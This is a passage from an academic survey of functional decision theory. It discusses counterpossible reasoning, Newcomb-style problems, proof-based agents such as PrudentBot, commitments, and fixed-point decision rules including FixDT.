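If she is certain that she will one-box, the denominator is 0 and the ratio is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the rule that EDT does not consider an action with probability 0, so an EDT agent who is certain of either action takes it. She can expect $990,000 if she is certain of one-boxing, but only $11,000 if she is certain of two-boxing. Dropping an action has the same effect as giving *y* or *z* a very low value, so both rows of the earlier table pass.

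Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who observed in 1977 that extreme probabilities like these can make an EDT agent do anything, regardless of what she knows about the world. For example, if she is certain that she will take $1 when she could have $100, she takes the $1.

Schwarz doubts that EDT has this consequence. He sees no reason to think that any number is greater than an undefined one, and he notes that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have denied that the conditional probability must be undefined. He is right that the rule for dropping actions is an extra assumption. But without it, the agent still needs a value for the other action, and the ratio does not provide one. If she is certain that she will two-box, her unconditional probabilities allow her to set the probability of a full box given one-boxing at 0.99, in which case she will prefer to one-box,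 or at 0, in which case she will still prefer to two-box.

A small amount of doubt about which output the agent will choose makes the values definite but not sensible. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an EDT agent who almost always takes the $1. For her, taking the $100 is strong evidence that a ray has hit her, so she values it at about $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1. By the same reasoning, an agent who almost always takes the $100 values taking the $1 at about −$999 and takes the $100. Both agents have well-defined values and accurate beliefs, but the first gives up $99 for nothing.

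An FDT agent takes the $100 whatever she believed beforehand, because the do-operator removes the correlation between her choice and the ray. This result again depends on a graph in which her output does not affect whether a ray hits her. If FDT instead conditioned on the function's output, the problem of extreme probabilities would return as soon as she worked out that output.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a speculative post on a personal website, answers Schwarz by suggesting that an FDT agent deliberately discard impossible outputs, since everything follows from supposing that the function returns one. Only the output that the function in fact returns is left, so FDT must recommend it. But this holds even if the function returns the worst available action, because no alternatives remain to compare it with.

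### Incoherent probabilities and suppositions without a date

Schwarz has two more objections, which apply even if some counterpossibles are false. One is that an agent who supposes an impossible output ends up with incoherent probabilities. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since otherwise she could hardly calculate anything. But some elementary truths entail that her function does not return the supposed output. She then gives probability 1 to those truths and probability 0 to something they entail, which violates the laws of probability.

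*Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates the difficulty by supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If nothing else changes, one can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 is not 6288. One could instead treat this pair of numbers as an exception to the rules of addition. But 1 + 6288 + 1047 could still be 7336, so the result of a sum would depend on how one groups its terms. Or "1048" could name some other number, and only the notation would be different. Similarly, if one supposes that FDT recommends two-boxing, FDT might have an exception at this one input or use a different procedure throughout, or "FDT" might refer to something else.

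Schwarz's objection also affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem proved by James Joyce also applies to FDT. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise expected utility. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a hypothetical scenario need not be a complete world. They compare it to notes on scratch paper, which may leave out a lot. Fiona's model of Newcomb's problem has only a few variables, none of which represents an axiom of arithmetic or a line of her code. When she sets her output to "two-box", the probabilities in the model still add up to 1. The incoherence appears only in a model that also contains the facts that determine her output.

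This answer works for small models, but someone has to decide what the model leaves out, and Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent's probabilities to cover the outputs of other mathematical functions too. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would violate if it returned a different output, and how this would affect other logical statements. They say it is not clear that these questions are meaningful.

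Schwarz also objects that the supposition is not about an event at a particular time and place. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that someone struck a match at noon. They keep the past almost the same, change that one event, and work out the consequences. But the supposition that FDT returns a certain output covers every system that has ever computed FDT on that input. According to Schwarz, there are no good models of how to suppose such a general claim, even when the claim is possible.

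He uses a case called Procreation to show how far the supposition reaches. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father might well not have had him, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. If the supposition affected only the man's own choice, FDT would recommend the opposite.

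### "Technical rather than philosophical"

The dependence on counterpossibles does not discourage Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, even though either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also doesn't need to handle every counterpossible, only questions such as how a predictor's guess would change if FDT had a different output. People already answer such questions fairly well, since they often notice when others are predicting them and take this into account.

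The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent who is still deliberating, because she does not yet know what her function returns and can explore each output as a mathematician explores an open conjecture. But exploring a conjecture means working out what follows from it, and everything follows from a false one. A mathematician who reaches a contradiction rejects the conjecture, but the agent in the five-and-ten problem reaches a spurious conclusion about the $10 bill and acts on it.

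While she is uncertain, the agent could also consider the probability that box B is full given that her function returns "two-box". *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay on a philosophy blog, argues that FDT cannot use this probability. Suppose the predictor looks only at whether the agent has a gene that correlates with two-boxing. Learning that her function one-boxes would make her think she lacks the gene and the box is full, so if she used this kind of probability, she would one-box. FDT is supposed to recommend two-boxing here, as it does when the predictor looks only at eye colour.

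She could restrict the comparison to how her output bears on the outputs of other algorithms. The essay answers with a modified smoking lesion problem, in which an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, worsens her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output is now evidence about that algorithm's output, so she refuses to smoke, just as an EDT agent does.

The essay mainly objects that FDT is too underspecified to recommend anything. In its example, the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an algorithm similar but not identical to the agent's, and the agent's algorithm in fact returns "one-box". FDT then needs to know whether the predictor's algorithm would return "two-box" in the impossible case where the agent's did. According to the essay, there is no fact of the matter, so FDT has no answer unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Even then, FDT needs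 a way to tell whether two algorithms are the same. The essay rejects the defence that this is an unsolved problem, because every FDT recommendation depends on answering a question of this kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT faces a similar difficulty, because a deterministic agent can take only one action, yet a CDT agent imagines taking others. Schwarz replies that when a CDT agent imagines one-boxing, she imagines a world in which her decision function outputs one-boxing, and such a world need not be impossible. The agent could have acted differently if the past had been slightly different or a law of nature had had an exception, and both are possible. But mathematics itself would have to be different for the same function to return a different output on the same input. CDT still needs a rule for what to keep fixed, but randomised trials can often show how outcomes depend on actions.

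The charge of underspecification is too strong when applied to equation (4) with its graph included. Given the usual graph for Newcomb's problem, the equation yields one-boxing, and an agent who is unsure of the graph can average over several without a precise theory of counterpossibles.

But there must be a fact about which graph is right, or the probabilities she gives to the graphs are not probabilities of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably call the difficulty technical if this fact exists and is only hard to discover, but no technique will find it if it doesn't exist. Human competence doesn't settle whether it exists, because people may agree about what a predictor would have done either because they have got something right or only because they share habits of imagination.

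Yudkowsky and Soares could also stop requiring graphs to be true. They describe hypothetical scenarios as instruments that an agent builds from her beliefs, and they prefer to judge decision theories by how much utility their followers get. They could judge graphs the same way. Comparing the utility of an agent who uses one graph with that of an agent who uses another does not require supposing anything impossible, because they are two different agents. But this comparison needs rules about which agents to compare and in which situations, and equation (4) does not contain them.

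## Proposals for giving unchosen policies a value

If every policy has a definite expected utility, the optimal policy has an explicit definition, and the fixed-point condition follows from that definition and isn't needed to select a policy. In Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 whichever her function returns, but only because someone drew the graph that way. A general proposal has to explain why these values are right.

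### Supposing that the agent runs a different algorithm

Kocurek finds that "my decision algorithm" can be read in two ways. On the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to the function δ that the agent actually runs, so if δ returns one-boxing, it is impossible that "my algorithm" returns two-boxing. On the *de dicto* reading, it refers in each possible world to whatever algorithm she runs there. Supposing that "my algorithm" returns two-boxing then only means supposing that she runs a different algorithm, which is possible. "The number of planets" is ambiguous in the same way. The number 8 could not have been odd, but there could have been an odd number of planets if one of the eight had never formed.

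In Newcomb's problem, the agent imagines having run a two-boxing algorithm all along. The predictor would have studied that algorithm and probably left box B empty, so the two actions get the same values as in Fiona's graph, but the agent doesn't have to suppose any false mathematics. Kocurek thinks this reading suits most people better, because they don't know which function describes their reasoning. The reading is close to Schwarz's "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" and, like it, doesn't change what an independent twin does.

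The problem returns for agents who satisfy a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ̂ stand for whatever algorithm the agent runs in each world. The condition is

$$P\big(\hat\delta = \delta \,\|\, \operatorname*{argmax}_x \hat\delta(\Delta, x) = a\big) = P\big(\hat\delta = \delta \,\|\, \operatorname*{argmax}_x \delta(\Delta, x) = a\big) = 1$$

The condition is that she is certain she would still be running δ, whichever output she supposes and on either reading. Supposing that her algorithm returns two-boxing then amounts to supposing that δ does. Kocurek suggests that a person might meet this condition after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and that a decision theorist might meet it by being sure of following one theory whatever it recommends. The most likely case is an artificial agent with access to its own source code.

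Access to source code is not enough by itself, however. An agent can know which program it runs and still believe that it would have been running another program if it had acted differently. Jessica Taylor develops this idea in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* with the example of a robot that learns its source code is A and takes action X. Later it simulates A, which returns X, but it remembers feeling that it could have taken action Y, so it seems to need a world in which A returns Y. Taylor answers that one program cannot produce two policies. If the robot had taken Y, its policy and therefore its source code would have been different, and it would never have seen that its code was A.

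Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code. It drops the usual assumption that an agent's observations depend only on its earlier actions, because the code the agent reads depends on its whole policy. But it blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, because a proof that A takes the $5 implies nothing about what an agent with different code would get for taking the $10.

It is hard to say which other program the agent would have had if it had acted differently. A commenter on the post imagines an agent that has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, where going left always pays 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, the agent must imagine a history that produced a program which goes right despite this experience. That history, including its payoffs, might be very different from the real one. If going right pays 100 there with probability *p* and 5 otherwise,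 its expected value is 5 + 95*p*. This is more than 10 when *p* exceeds 1/19, so the agent goes right and gets 5 instead of 10.

Taylor replies that the alternative is stranger, because it requires imagining that a program built to maximise utility goes right and is still maximising utility. Taylor also compares the difficulty to the smoking lesion problem and expects the approach to have much in common with EDT, because an agent's policy becomes evidence about the process that produced it. This is a large concession, since FDT is supposed to ignore such evidence.

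A simple repair is to suppose that the other program is A with an exception for this one observation, which is the smallest possible change. The rest of the agent's history can then stay as it was, and going right is worth 5. This gives every policy a value as long as payoffs depend only on what the agent does, but it is less reliable when payoffs also depend on how the agent reaches its decision. Taylor mentions Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll blows up the bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason, and a hard-coded exception might count as a bad reason.

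Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, gets a similar result with ordinary causation. In policy-based causal decision theory, the agent's policy is a separate node in the causal graph, upstream of her act and of any prediction about it. In Barnett's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist offers the agent $1,000 on Monday, having put $1,000,000 in her bank account on Friday if he expected her to refuse. If her policy was already in place on Friday, it could cause his prediction. Setting it to "refuse" therefore makes the million likely, and the supposition describes a possible situation. But in Barnett's graphs, every correlation has a causal explanation. The agent's policy cannot affect any cause she shares with an independent twin, so she must treat the twin's choice as fixed.

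### Keeping the algorithm and changing the world or the words

An agent who satisfies Counterfactual Robustness has to suppose something impossible. Kocurek describes three kinds of account on which some conditionals with impossible antecedents are false.

The first proposal adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranks them all by how close they are to ours. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, compares "if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is" with "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is." The two sentences seem to conflict, but the standard account makes both true. With impossible worlds, which one is true depends on whether whales behave differently in the closest worlds where they are fish.

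In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on the closest world in which δ returns "two-box". In Fiona's calculation, both she and the predictor get the new output there, and little else changes. Another impossible world arguably differs less from ours, because δ returns "two-box" only when she computes it and still returns "one-box" for the predictor. Box B is then full with probability 0.99, so two-boxing is worth

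$$0.99 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 991{,}000$$

dollars, and beats one-boxing by $1,000.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a much bigger change. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have radically different laws, and perhaps no atoms and nothing of value. If every unchosen output leads to such a world, each is worth less than the output the function returns. One-boxing and two-boxing then both satisfy the fixed-point condition, so the ranking does not determine which to choose.

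The second kind of account extends causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. FDT's own graph is a model of this kind. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes what it would take to construct one. Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays each player $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. The opponent makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time. If the graph has an arrow from the agent's output to the opponent's move, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = $1.60 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = $1.40. Without the arrow, defecting is worth $1 more than cooperating.

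To draw the arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent, someone has to recognise that algorithm inside the opponent, even if the opponent's code is obfuscated or in another programming language. They also need a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects others. This rule is clear if the opponent's program contains the instruction "copy the agent 80% of the time", but not if the opponent has an imperfect model of the agent and never refers to her algorithm directly.

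Kocurek doubts that one ranking or graph suits every case, and suggests that artificial agents could learn which rankings or graphs yield the most utility in typical situations. In repeated Newcomb problems, agents whose graph includes the arrow to the prediction would average $990,000 and the others $11,000, so training would favour the arrow. But training would equally favour a false graph that led to the same actions.

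Kocurek prefers the third kind of account, on which the agent supposes a change in what her words mean. Someone who says "if a tomato were a vegetable, this would be a vegetable soup" is imagining a different use of the word rather than a different tomato. This account offers a reply to Schwarz's objection that impossible suppositions make probabilities incoherent. The agent may suppose "*A* and not *A*" and give it probability 1, because within the supposition her "not" need not have its usual meaning. A theorist describing her beliefs can write the usual "not" with a different symbol and still assign probabilities that obey all the laws of probability.

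To evaluate two-boxing, the agent looks for an interpretation that makes "δ returns two-boxing" true and checks what else is true under it. If "δ" names a two-boxing function wherever it occurs, including in "the predictor models δ", box B is probably empty, and two-boxing is worth $11,000. But the agent could instead let "two-boxing" in that sentence mean one-boxing. The sentence is then true as things stand, and box B is probably full. Kocurek's formula combines that probability with the payoff of actually taking both boxes, so the result is again $991,000. Kocurek would exclude this perverse interpretation, since only a few "reasonable" ones count. But which interpretations are reasonable depends on context, and Kocurek grants that the problem remains to this extent.

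### The environment as a function of the policy

Programmers have an everyday way to ask what would happen under a different policy. They write the environment as a program that takes the policy as an argument, and run it on each policy in turn. Newcomb's problem then looks like this:

```
def newcomb(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    with probability 0.01: flip prediction
    box_B = 1,000,000 if prediction is "one-box", else 0
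    choice = policy()
    return box_B if choice is "one-box", else box_B + 1,000
```

Averaged over the predictor's errors, the program returns the same values as Fiona's graph. The optimal policy then has an explicit definition:

$$f^* \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{f}\; \mathrm{Env}(f)$$

This involves nothing impossible, since the program can compute the payoff of a policy that the agent doesn't follow, just as a tax program can compute the tax on an income that nobody earns. For the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor's line becomes policy("full"), and the agent's line uses whatever she sees. The program then returns the same four values as before.

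The dispute between CDT and FDT becomes one about which program describes the world. Suppose the program has a line after the prediction that lets the agent change her choice without affecting the prediction. Two-boxing then earns $1,000 more whatever is in box B, and CDT's advice is correct. FDT's advice is correct if the agent can change her choice only by changing the policy that the predictor also runs.

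So the programmer must decide which parts of the world call the policy. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, with the same payoffs as before. One program computes the twin's move by calling policy() a second time. Another runs separate code that happens to do the same thing as the agent's actual policy. If the agent in fact cooperates, the two programs return:

| Policy | Twin's move calls the policy | Twin's move comes from separate code |
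| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate (the actual policy) | $2 | $2 |
| Defect | $1 | $3 |

The programs give the same results for everything that actually happens and differ only on the policy she doesn't follow, so watching her play cannot show which program is right. Watching other agents play could help, but the twin's code would have to change along with theirs, and someone would have to decide when it does.

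Benson-Tilsen (2014) notes in *UDT with Known Search Order* that substituting each policy into the universe evaluates it correctly, as long as the payoff depends only on what the agent does. The paper still studies agents that refer to their own algorithm, because they could use logic to recognise other copies of themselves. With Env(*f*), the programmer has already found the copies and replaced each with a call to the policy.

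### When two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill argues that no fact determines whether something is a copy. Two calculators could behave identically except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the sign marks negative numbers in that country, the second calculator computes the negative of each answer. But if it marks positive numbers there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. In MacAskill's view, there are only two physical processes and several ways to interpret them. Whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm therefore depends on interpretation, and so does FDT's advice.

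The objection also implies that an output's value could change for reasons unrelated to the choice. On most accounts of computation, a single physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm under some interpretation, the economy would be different in the world where FDT returned a different output. This would be like the environment program calling the policy in the part that computes the economy.

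MacAskill also imagines a physical cause that affects both an agent's tendency to one-box and the contents of box B. An agent following FDT treats this as a mere correlation and two-boxes. If the cause gradually became more complicated until it amounted to a predictor, the agent would have to switch to one-boxing at some exact point, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. An agent who averages over graphs can make the change less abrupt. The value she assigns to one-boxing rises gradually as she becomes more confident that the cause models her reasoning, and the two options are equally good at the point where her choice switches. But this works only if there is a fact about whether the cause models her reasoning.

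A more pragmatic version of FDT tries to do without such a fact. The agent starts with the action CDT recommends and its expected utility. She then looks for a translation between the inputs and outputs of her own reasoning and those of some process in the world. For the calculators, the translation is easy: add or remove a minus sign. She tests each translation by looking for inputs on which it fails, and estimates how likely it is to be right. If acting on a translation has higher expected utility than the CDT action, she acts on it, and otherwise she follows CDT.

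The translation is easy to find if the predictor runs a simulation, but there is none if the predictor looks only at a gene, because nobody has seen the gene change with the decision. In the gene case, the agent therefore takes both boxes. The economy is also excluded, since nobody knows a translation between it and a person's reasoning that the person could use.

But the comparison with CDT reintroduces a problem that equation (4) had avoided. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent has fully confirmed the translation, so that one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. Her CDT baseline is two-boxing, worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, where *p* is her probability that box B is full. She one-boxes only if *p* is below 0.999. If she is certain that she will one-box, *p* is 1, and she takes both boxes. To avoid this, she would have to use the translation to value two-boxing too, at $1,000, as Fiona does.

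Testing is also limited, because it can show only that two processes agree on the inputs the agent tries. The pragmatic agent takes this agreement as a reason to suppose that they would still agree if both returned an output that neither in fact returns. Most people would find that reasonable, but it relies on the same assumption as the arrow in Fiona's graph, which the tests now support but do not prove.

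### Agents that act on what they can prove

An agent that reasons about programs may be able to find its own copies. LaVictoire and colleagues study programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. They mention an earlier approach that looks for fixed points among strategies that respond to each other's output. This approach is not an algorithm, because in many interesting cases there are several fixed points or none. If the programs respond to proofs about each other instead, provability logic guarantees exactly one outcome.

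Their program FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages. Nobody has to tell it that they are versions of itself. Its weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, though it would earn more by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by making two checks before it cooperates:

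1. Peano arithmetic must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. Arithmetic, with the added axiom that arithmetic is consistent, must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The second check replaces the question "What would my opponent do if I defected?" If PrudentBot cooperates, its defecting is impossible, but what the opponent does against DefectBot is an ordinary fact. The extra axiom is needed for opponents like FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists without assuming its own consistency.

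cousin_it extends this kind of reasoning to decisions in general. The agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, that outcome follows", and takes the action that goes with the best outcome. Fallenstein describes the general structure in a comment on the post. Let the sentences *A*₁ to *A*ₘ state what the agent does. The decision problem determines the outcomes by formulas *G*ⱼ, and the decision theory determines the actions by formulas *F*ᵢ, which may mention actions and outcomes only inside a □. Together they give

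$$A_i \leftrightarrow F_i\big(A_1, \dots, A_m,\; G_1(A_1, \dots, A_m), \dots, G_n(A_1, \dots, A_m)\big)$$

Every action on the right-hand side is inside a □, so the equations have exactly one solution. The agent's choice is therefore a fixed point that the equations also define, and both readings give the same action.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, let *A* mean that the agent one-boxes, and let it consider the outcomes $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. From a description of the problem, arithmetic proves "if *A*, then $1,000,000" and "if not *A*, then $1,000". Assuming that arithmetic proves nothing false, spurious sentences cannot interfere:

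1. Suppose arithmetic also proved *A*. It would then prove "if not *A*, then $1,001,000", because the "if" part is false.
2. That is the best outcome on the list, so the agent would two-box.
3. *A* would then be false, although arithmetic had proved it.

The same argument rules out a proof of "not *A*". The agent is left with the two correct sentences and one-boxes.

The argument relies on $1,001,000 being on the list, although no policy can earn it. Benson-Tilsen shows how much such details matter by studying agents that check the possible payoffs of each action in a known order and stop at the first one they can prove. The choice depends only on each action's actual payoff and on the payoff the agent checks first. Applied to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the theorem gives results such as these:

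| Checked first for one-boxing | Checked first for two-boxing | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $1,000 | Two-boxes |
| $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | One-boxes |

In the first row, suppose arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't one-box. Then it also proves that one-boxing leads to $0, and the agent checks this first and stops there. Two-boxing looks better at $1,000, so the agent two-boxes. So if arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't one-box, it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore does prove that the agent doesn't one-box, and the agent ends up with $1,000.

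Benson-Tilsen proves that the only search orders that guarantee the best action, whatever the payoffs are, check the highest possible payoff first for every action. If the agent could prove that it won't take some action, that action would look as good as possible. Vladimir Nesov had earlier proposed a rule with the same effect, called "playing chicken with the universe", under which the agent immediately takes any action that it can prove it won't take. Assuming that arithmetic is sound, the agent never finds such a proof, so the action's value comes from the problem itself.

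One drawback is that the agent deliberately keeps itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen is not sure that such an agent would keep the rule if it could delete it from its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent that immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability 0 might only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

Some values also have no proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe that pays 5 for action 2. For action 1, it pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if arithmetic proves that action 1 leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. One can reason within arithmetic as follows:

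1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then there is a proof that, if it takes action 1, arithmetic is consistent.
2. One can check that proof in finitely many steps, so arithmetic also proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. Arithmetic therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic is then inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

Arithmetic thus proves that action 1 leads to 0, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. But arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, so an environment program that takes the action as its argument returns 10 for action 1. The two methods assign 0 and 10 to the same unchosen action, and the proof-based agent gets half of what it could have had.

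Counterfactual nonrealism, the first of Taylor's two alternatives, is the view that there is no fact about what would have followed from a different action. An undecided agent can still choose by reasoning with ordinary "if–then" sentences about the actions it considers possible. Once it knows what it does, every such sentence about the other actions is trivially true. Taylor points out that agents with different amounts of knowledge would judge the same choice differently, so no common standard would show whether an agent had chosen well. On this view, a policy is optimal only relative to what someone has not yet worked out. Taylor came to prefer policy-dependent source code partly for this reason.

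### Policies as commitments

MacAskill complains that it is unclear what FDT is supposed to evaluate. It could be acts, agents, decision procedures or the outputs of those procedures, and what counts as doing best depends on the answer. Some readers sympathetic to FDT suggest that it evaluates commitments. On this view, the value of a policy is what the agent could have expected if she had committed to it before anyone predicted her.

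This is an ordinary causal question. An agent who commits to one-boxing before the predictor studies her makes a full box likely, so the two possible commitments also get the values in Fiona's graph. A CDT agent would agree if she could commit in time. An experimenter could assign commitments at random and record the payoffs, which is not possible with the outputs of a fixed function. An agent who learns of the problem too late can still ask which commitment would have been best, and answering doesn't require her to suppose anything impossible.

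However, the value of a commitment depends on when the agent makes it, so anyone using this proposal has to choose a time. In counterfactual mugging, committing to pay is worth $45 before the coin toss but costs the agent $10 once she has seen heads. The proposal also still doesn't handle the independent twin, because the agent's commitment doesn't cause the twin to make one.

Critics and defenders of FDT can agree on every policy's value and still disagree about what the agent should do. In a case that MacAskill calls Bomb, an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb if a predictor expected her to take Right. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases. She finds a note explaining that the predictor expected Right, so the bomb is in Left. If she values her life at *D* dollars, committing to Left costs her *D*/10²⁴ dollars on average and committing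 to Right costs $100, so committing to Left is better unless *D* is more than 10²⁶. Under FDT, she should take Left, even though she will burn to death. MacAskill replies that an agent who is certain what each action will lead to should take the action with the better result, which is Right.

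## What a fixed-point reading would have to prove

Even when every policy has a value, a fixed-point reading of equation (4) gives advice only if someone can show four things:

1. At least one policy satisfies the condition.
2. If several policies satisfy it, some rule selects one.
3. The selected policy is good.
4. An agent can reach that policy by reasoning or by learning.

The answers depend on what else changes when an agent considers a different action. The condition that follows from FDT lets a predictor's guess change with the agent's output, and every optimal policy satisfies it. CDT's condition holds the guess fixed, and any ratifiable policy satisfies it. Most published results are about ratifiable policies. They show how a fixed-point condition can fail, but FDT's condition need not fail in the same cases.

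### What the fixed point in Death in Damascus is worth

In the version of the problem in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1, a CDT agent who can randomise has exactly one fixed point. At that point she flees with probability 0.4995, and staying and fleeing both look worth $499.50.

Whether she can really expect that much depends on what Death foresees. Suppose he foresees only her odds and picks his own city by a separate draw with the same odds. If she flees with probability *f*, she survives whenever the two draws differ, so her expected payoff is

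$$V(f) = 1000 \times 2f(1-f) - f = 1999f - 2000f^2$$

At *f* = 0.4995 this is $499.50, as she calculated. The maximum, at *f* = 0.49975, is about a hundredth of a cent higher, so the fixed point is very good but not optimal. An FDT agent who can choose randomised actions would choose 0.49975, because when she imagines different odds for herself, she imagines them for Death too.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes that Death also foresees how her draw will come out, so he is always in the city she ends up in. She dies either way and pays $1 whenever she flees, which makes the same fixed point worth about −$0.50. An FDT agent stays in Damascus and dies without paying the $1. The CDT agent's calculation uses only the probability that Death is in each city, which is the same in both versions, so she still expects $499.50.

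The philosopher Arif Ahmed's Random Coin problem shows a larger gap. Fleeing is now free, and the agent can pay $1 for a coin whose result Death cannot foresee. Buying it gives her an even chance of survival, worth $499 after the price, while without it she is certain to die. A CDT agent never buys it because, whatever she believes about Death's location, the values she gives to staying and fleeing add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is $500 or more. FDT recommends buying the coin, but no fixed point includes buying it, and every fixed point is worth nothing.

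### Selecting the best fixed point

FixDT (fixed-point decision theory) makes choosing among fixed points an explicit step. It is meant for beliefs that help make themselves true. In an example from Hilary Greaves, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so any degree of confidence is accurate once he has it. Under FixDT, he should be certain of success, because that is the accurate belief that gives him the best chance of succeeding.

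Most decision theories start with an agent's probabilities. FixDT starts with a map *b* that takes one probability distribution and returns another. The value *b*(*p*) is what the agent expects the world to be like if she settles on *p*. If her beliefs make no difference to the world, *b* returns the same distribution whatever *p* is. She may settle only on a *p* for which *b*(*p*) = *p*, and among those she takes the one with the highest expected utility:

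$$p^* \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{p\,:\;b(p)=p}\; \mathbb{E}_p[U]$$

This formula defines *p*\* using a constraint. The constraint, *b*(*p*) = *p*, may have many solutions, but *p*\* does not appear on the right-hand side of the full formula, so *b* and *U* determine *p*\* up to ties.

Suppose a robot's belief controls its motor directly. If it gives probability *p* to the motor's turning on, the motor turns on with probability

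$$b(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

Setting this equal to *p* gives *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. If a running motor is worth $10, they are worth $0, $5 and $10. The robot therefore settles on 1, and the motor starts. FixDT's proponents like that the theory needs no separate list of actions, because an action is just a part of the world that responds to the agent's beliefs.

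Without some assumption about *b*, a fixed point may not exist. For the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below ½", *b* returns 1 if her probability is below ½, since the sentence is then true, and 0 otherwise, so no probability is a fixed point. FixDT rules out such cases by requiring *b* to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. A continuous version of this *b* falls steeply from 1 to 0 and has a fixed point on the way down. FixDT's proponents defend the requirement by arguing that an agent can know herself only so exactly.

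An earlier post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, expected logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT and UDT, to take a similar form. It argues that an agent who models her own thinking well enough to predict her next action has in effect decided on it. Some predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, someone who believes she can improve herself works at it and improves, while someone who believes she can't doesn't try, so both are right. The post concludes that the real decision is which of these self-fulfilling predictions, or fixed points, to choose, and that the agent should choose the most effective one.

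A commenter objects that someone can predict her own laziness perfectly and still be lazy. The post's author replies that a correct algorithm chooses the optimal decision "by its very definition", so predicting that algorithm leads to the optimal decision. But this makes the fixed point optimal by definition, when its optimality is one of the things that needs proof.

A selection rule can also ignore utility on purpose. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) considers an AI system that only answers questions, in cases where the answer affects what happens. A system that chose among self-fulfilling answers would be steering the world, which its designers want to avoid. The paper's system instead reports a set of probabilities, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem picks out one self-consistent set. That theorem requires an order-preserving operation, where Brouwer's requires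 a continuous one, and unlike Brouwer's it supplies a canonical fixed point. For FDT, such a rule would select a fixed point, but the canonical fixed point need not be the best one.

### Attracting and repelling fixed points

The robot can find all three fixed points if it solves the equation. If it instead revises its belief step by step, replacing *p* with *b*(*p*) each time, the result depends on where it starts:

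| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting from 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Starting from 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 | 0.998 |

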